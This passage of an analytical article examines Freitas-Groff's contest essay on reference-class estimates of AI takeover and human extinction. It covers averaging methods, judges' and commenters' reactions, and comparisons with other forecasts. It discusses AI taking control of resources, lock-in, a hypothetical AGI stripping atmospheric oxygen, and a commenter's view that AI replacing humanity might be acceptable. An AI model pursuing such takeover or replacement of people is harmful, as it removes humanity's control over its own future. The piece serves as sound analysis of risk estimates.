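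The essay's own inputs therefore don't support the upper end of the headline range. Calculated consistently, the fifty-year geometric mean would be about 2% and the arithmetic mean about 16%, so the geometric mean would become the lower of the two, as it is for extinction. The arithmetic mean is the better one to use here anyway. If AI is equally likely to control 0.01% or 50% of resources, the expected share is the arithmetic mean, 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%.

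His broader finding still holds after the correction. The expected share of resources under AI control is about four times the chance of extinction using arithmetic means (15.7% against 3.75%) and over fifty times using geometric means (1.8% against 0.032%). But his statement that existential risk should lie between the two ranges now needs qualifying, because the ranges overlap. It would lie between about 4% and 16% using arithmetic means, or between 0.03% and 1.8% using geometric means.

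### Control without losing autonomy

Freitas-Groff was surprised that his probability of takeover was so much higher than his probability of extinction. He thinks the gap supports worries about lock-in, the possibility that advanced AI fixes the world's values or institutions for a very long time. He points out that AI seems likely to run much of what people now run, that humans and their organisations have captured a great deal of the world's resources, and that inventions have transformed the world but never ended humanity.

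The gap between the resource and extinction estimates comes largely from organisations, inventions and automation, where AI can score highly on resources without anyone losing anything. The animal class, which Freitas-Groff trusts most, contributes little to the gap, with fifty-year means of 5.99% for resources and 6.69% for extinction.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked which losses of autonomy people should worry about, given that AI control looked so much more likely than extinction. Freitas-Groff replied that a high figure for takeover is compatible with human control, and that the exercise had not changed how much he worried about losing autonomy.

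Freitas-Groff's rough guess that AI will erode human autonomy over 10% of the future was "a sort of midpoint" between the chance of extinction and the degree of AI influence. The midpoint of his fifty-year arithmetic means is 9.7%. But the midpoint of two quantities is not evidence about a third, and none of the four inputs measures how often people lose control of systems they depend on. His own probabilities for both quantities are also higher than the priors, so their midpoint should be higher too. The 10% may therefore understate his view, although he also said that his earlier views would have been close to that figure.

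## How the prize judges and other readers responded

### The award

In September 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the essay $37,500, one of two second prizes in a contest with 135 entries and six winners. Schukraft (2023) cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they disagreed with. He could also imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners.

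The announcement gives no reasons why any particular entry won, so it is unclear whether the judges valued Freitas-Groff's numbers, his method or only the clarity of the exercise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained in the comments that readers couldn't tell which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had mostly rejected.

Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought the choice of winners suggested that Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI, and asked by how much. Schukraft replied that its employees held a range of opinions and that the winners had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". Because the contest was meant to find the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's outlook, he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of the risks. The judges had put the chance of catastrophe at about 5% to 50% beforehand, and the prize does not show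 that they lowered their estimates to 4%.

### Weak evidence

Commenters on the announcement mostly argued about a first-prize entry on interest rates. Freitas-Groff's essay came up mainly in a complaint by Zach Stein-Perlman, whom Freitas-Groff had thanked for pointers or feedback. Stein-Perlman wrote that two of the winning essays, especially this one, were very weak evidence even if they were basically right. He gave no reasons and said he had engaged only shallowly with the winning posts. He commented because he feared people would defer to Open Philanthropy's judgment and add the winners to reading lists.

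The essay's own numbers mostly support him. In the species estimates, the pooled mean ranges from 0.2% to 27%, depending on which animals seem most like AI, and a range that wide can't help anyone choose between 1% and 10%.

The estimate is more useful against extreme views. Freitas-Groff concludes that worrying about AGI is not a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of enormous stakes determines what one should do. He also concludes that most reference classes don't support a greater than 50% chance of doom. Both conclusions would hold even if the 4% mean were ten times too high or too low.

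Stein-Perlman named Cotra's *Biological Anchors* as an example of excellent quantitative work on AI forecasting. Freitas-Groff lists the same report among the successes of reference-class forecasting, broadly understood. The two may therefore disagree more about how closely past cases must resemble AI for their frequency to be informative than about whether to use past cases.

### False security

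A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the essay would create a false sense of security. Freitas-Groff lists reasons to doubt each reference class, and this reader found three of them overpowering: biological extinctions may have different causes, intelligent species may differ in kind from superhuman AGI, and AGI, unlike an asteroid, would pursue goals. The reader argued that AGI could threaten all carbon-based life, for instance by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its machinery corroding. In a second comment, the reader said that people might accept a 1% risk of extinction for a 99% chance of utopia, even though 1% of humanity is 80 million people.

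Only the last of the three reasons clearly implies that the priors are too low. If animals are a poor guide to AI, the true risk could be either higher or lower than the priors.

Freitas-Groff's advice to update from his priors also leaves room for much higher estimates. Someone who starts from 3.75% has to multiply the odds by about 26 to reach 50%, and by about 230 to reach 90%. Someone who starts from the geometric mean of 0.032% has to multiply them by about 3,100 to reach 50%. A reader who thinks doom is the default outcome can therefore accept the 3.75% prior, but needs evidence that is at least 26 times as likely in a world where AI causes extinction as in one where it doesn't.

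The worry about how people will use a low number is harder to dismiss, since many will see only the headline. But 4% is not reassuring, because by the reader's own arithmetic it means about 300 million expected deaths.

The essay seems to have few later citations. One appeared when the same reader discussed a bet on human extinction with another of the essay's commenters, who recommended the essay on the question of priors. The commenter's own prior was much lower. They started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, which implies an extinction risk of about one in a million a year, and divided that by ten because humans have tight control of AI development. They guessed that the chance of extinction would be only 0.01% even if the world economy grew by 30% in a single year. That is the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range, so his averages should have made the commenter more worried.

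### Extinction without catastrophe

The same commenter had argued under the essay that human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe. They defined existential risk as the risk of a major reduction in the expected value of the future, measured by the total welfare of all beings, human or not. They argued that humans have contributed to the extinction of many species without causing much existential risk in this sense. Humans also seem better able than other species to improve the world, and advanced AI might be better still. On this view, AI could replace us without making the future worse, and could even do so gently, by persuading people to have fewer children while a booming economy provided for them.

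The record of animal extinctions doesn't support the gentle version of the claim. Humans wiped out other species by hunting them and destroying their habitats, usually as a side effect of feeding themselves, and made little effort to limit suffering. The broader claim depends on whether AI systems would have good lives or create good lives for others, and the extinction of the mammoths is no evidence either way.

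The objection makes little difference to the contest, because Schukraft had named extinction as a recognisable case of existential catastrophe. But anyone who accepts the objection should reject Freitas-Groff's suggestion that existential risk lies between his extinction and takeover figures, since the risk could be lower than both.

### Which average to use

The choice of average alone accounts for the difference between 0.03% and 4%. Commenters on the contest results argued about the same choice in another winning entry, Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which pooled survey responses using the geometric mean of odds. Stein-Perlman called that an irrelevant statistic and said the headline figure should have been the mean of the probabilities, 9.7%. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, objected that a single respondent who answered 0% would make the result zero.

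Jaime Sevilla, whose 2021 post Freitas-Groff cites for the method, thought Bates had made a bigger mistake by treating people's answers about each stage of the risk as independent. He also replied that the arithmetic mean has the opposite flaw. If one expert in ten gives a high probability, the average can't fall below a tenth of it, whatever the other nine think. He would either ignore anyone who answers exactly zero or clip the most extreme forecasts to the 5th and 95th percentiles. Clipping would also suit Freitas-Groff's list of known threats, which includes a minuscule estimate for vacuum collapse.

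Sevilla mainly argued that the geometric mean of odds has the best record in predicting complex events. On 856 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, a weighted version had a Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.116, against 0.122 for the weighted arithmetic mean. He saw no case for switching methods without a clear theoretical reason to treat AI risk differently.

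However, that record comes from pooling people's forecasts. A forecaster on Metaculus can weigh many kinds of evidence and allow for the chance of being wrong, but a reference-class frequency includes no such allowance. For example, the asteroid figure is roughly what the risk would be if AI were like an asteroid.

In a follow-up to his 2021 post, Sevilla recommended the mean of probabilities for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. He also preferred it when someone asked about extinction estimates made by fitting several distributions to the same data, as Freitas-Groff did for the risk from AI accidents. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also favours the mean of probabilities, using the example of someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust.

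The arithmetic mean is also safer for making decisions. One critic of Sevilla's recommendation imagined choosing between a certain prize worth 10 and a gamble on a prize worth 500. Two experts put the chance of winning the gamble at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, which makes the gamble worth 25, while the geometric mean is about 1%, which makes it worth only 5. If the second expert had said 0.0000001%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but someone using the geometric mean would refuse the gamble even for a prize worth 500,000. People deciding whether to guard against extinction face a similar choice, and they shouldn't dismiss a plausible high estimate because another estimate is tiny.

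Freitas-Groff already uses the arithmetic mean when he divides the megafauna figure by eight great ape species. His procedure for geometric means would replace the zeros for the other seven species with 50%, giving a result of 50%.

These points make 4% the more defensible summary of his data. But the arithmetic mean requires each weight to be the probability that its class is the right model, and he did not choose the weights that way. The species class has over half of the implied weight, so anyone who adopts the 4% implicitly assumes that the species record is more likely than not the right guide to AI.

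### Other ways to estimate the risk

A year before Freitas-Groff, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt also looked at species extinctions in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2022), but mainly to find out what causes catastrophes. He estimated their frequency from human history, counting 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every 50 years. Events ten times as deadly were about a tenth as common, which gives a 5% chance of one that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years. He personally expected AI to add another 10 percentage points.

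Steinhardt did not extend this pattern to extinction. Doing so would imply that humans die out about once every 5,000 years, which is inconsistent with the species having lasted for hundreds of thousands of years.

His account of the causes helps with the hardest choice in Freitas-Groff's species class, whether to treat AI as another human or as an average ape. Most predators don't exterminate their prey, because when prey become scarce the predators starve and the prey recover. Humans could eat many other foods, so their population didn't collapse as they hunted some species to extinction. By analogy, AI that needs people to run its power plants and chip factories is more like an ordinary predator, and AI that can run them itself is more like the humans who hunted megafauna. The 50% figure would become more relevant as AI grew less dependent on people.

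Two of Steinhardt's other findings suggest that Freitas-Groff's species figures may be too high. The review Steinhardt followed attributed most of the Eurasian extinctions to climate change, whereas the 50% figure counts all losses after humans arrived as caused by humans. Steinhardt also considered measuring time by economic growth instead of years, much as Freitas-Groff measures it by computation. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous 19 centuries, so if catastrophes tracked growth, they should have become far more frequent, but in his data so far they didn't seem to have.

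Freitas-Groff's figures can also be compared with forecasts by people who considered the arguments about AI directly. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, 169 people took part between June and October 2022 and forecast various risks. They included experts and superforecasters, who have strong records on mostly short-range questions. The table gives their median estimates of the chance that humans go extinct, and its last two rows come from a smaller follow-up survey.

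| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Freitas-Groff assumes that superhuman AGI arrives, so the last two rows are the closest match. His arithmetic mean of 3.75% falls between the two groups' estimates for 2100, while his geometric mean is about one-thirtieth of even the superforecasters' figure. This comparison supports the 4% only mildly. Nobody can score these forecasts for decades, so for the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT.

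The superforecasters' estimates are a reason to give less weight to one of Freitas-Groff's reference classes, the class of known threats. The superforecasters were more sceptical of AI risk than the experts, but they still rated extinction by 2100 about 90 times as likely from AI as from causes that humans don't create. They had plenty of social context, so their estimates don't settle his bet about how readers without it would rank AI.

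Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach for public policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster who wants to persuade a sceptic from past frequencies needs a suitable reference class, and that AI extinction doesn't have one. Freitas-Groff agrees that superhuman AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented", but thinks it fits loosely into several classes. A loose fit is enough for someone who wants a starting point and is free to adjust it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to that, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, which would include a grantmaker like Open Philanthropy. But a regulator who cited the 4% would have to convince sceptics that AI belongs in the same class as humans arriving among the mammoths, and counting past extinctions can't establish that.
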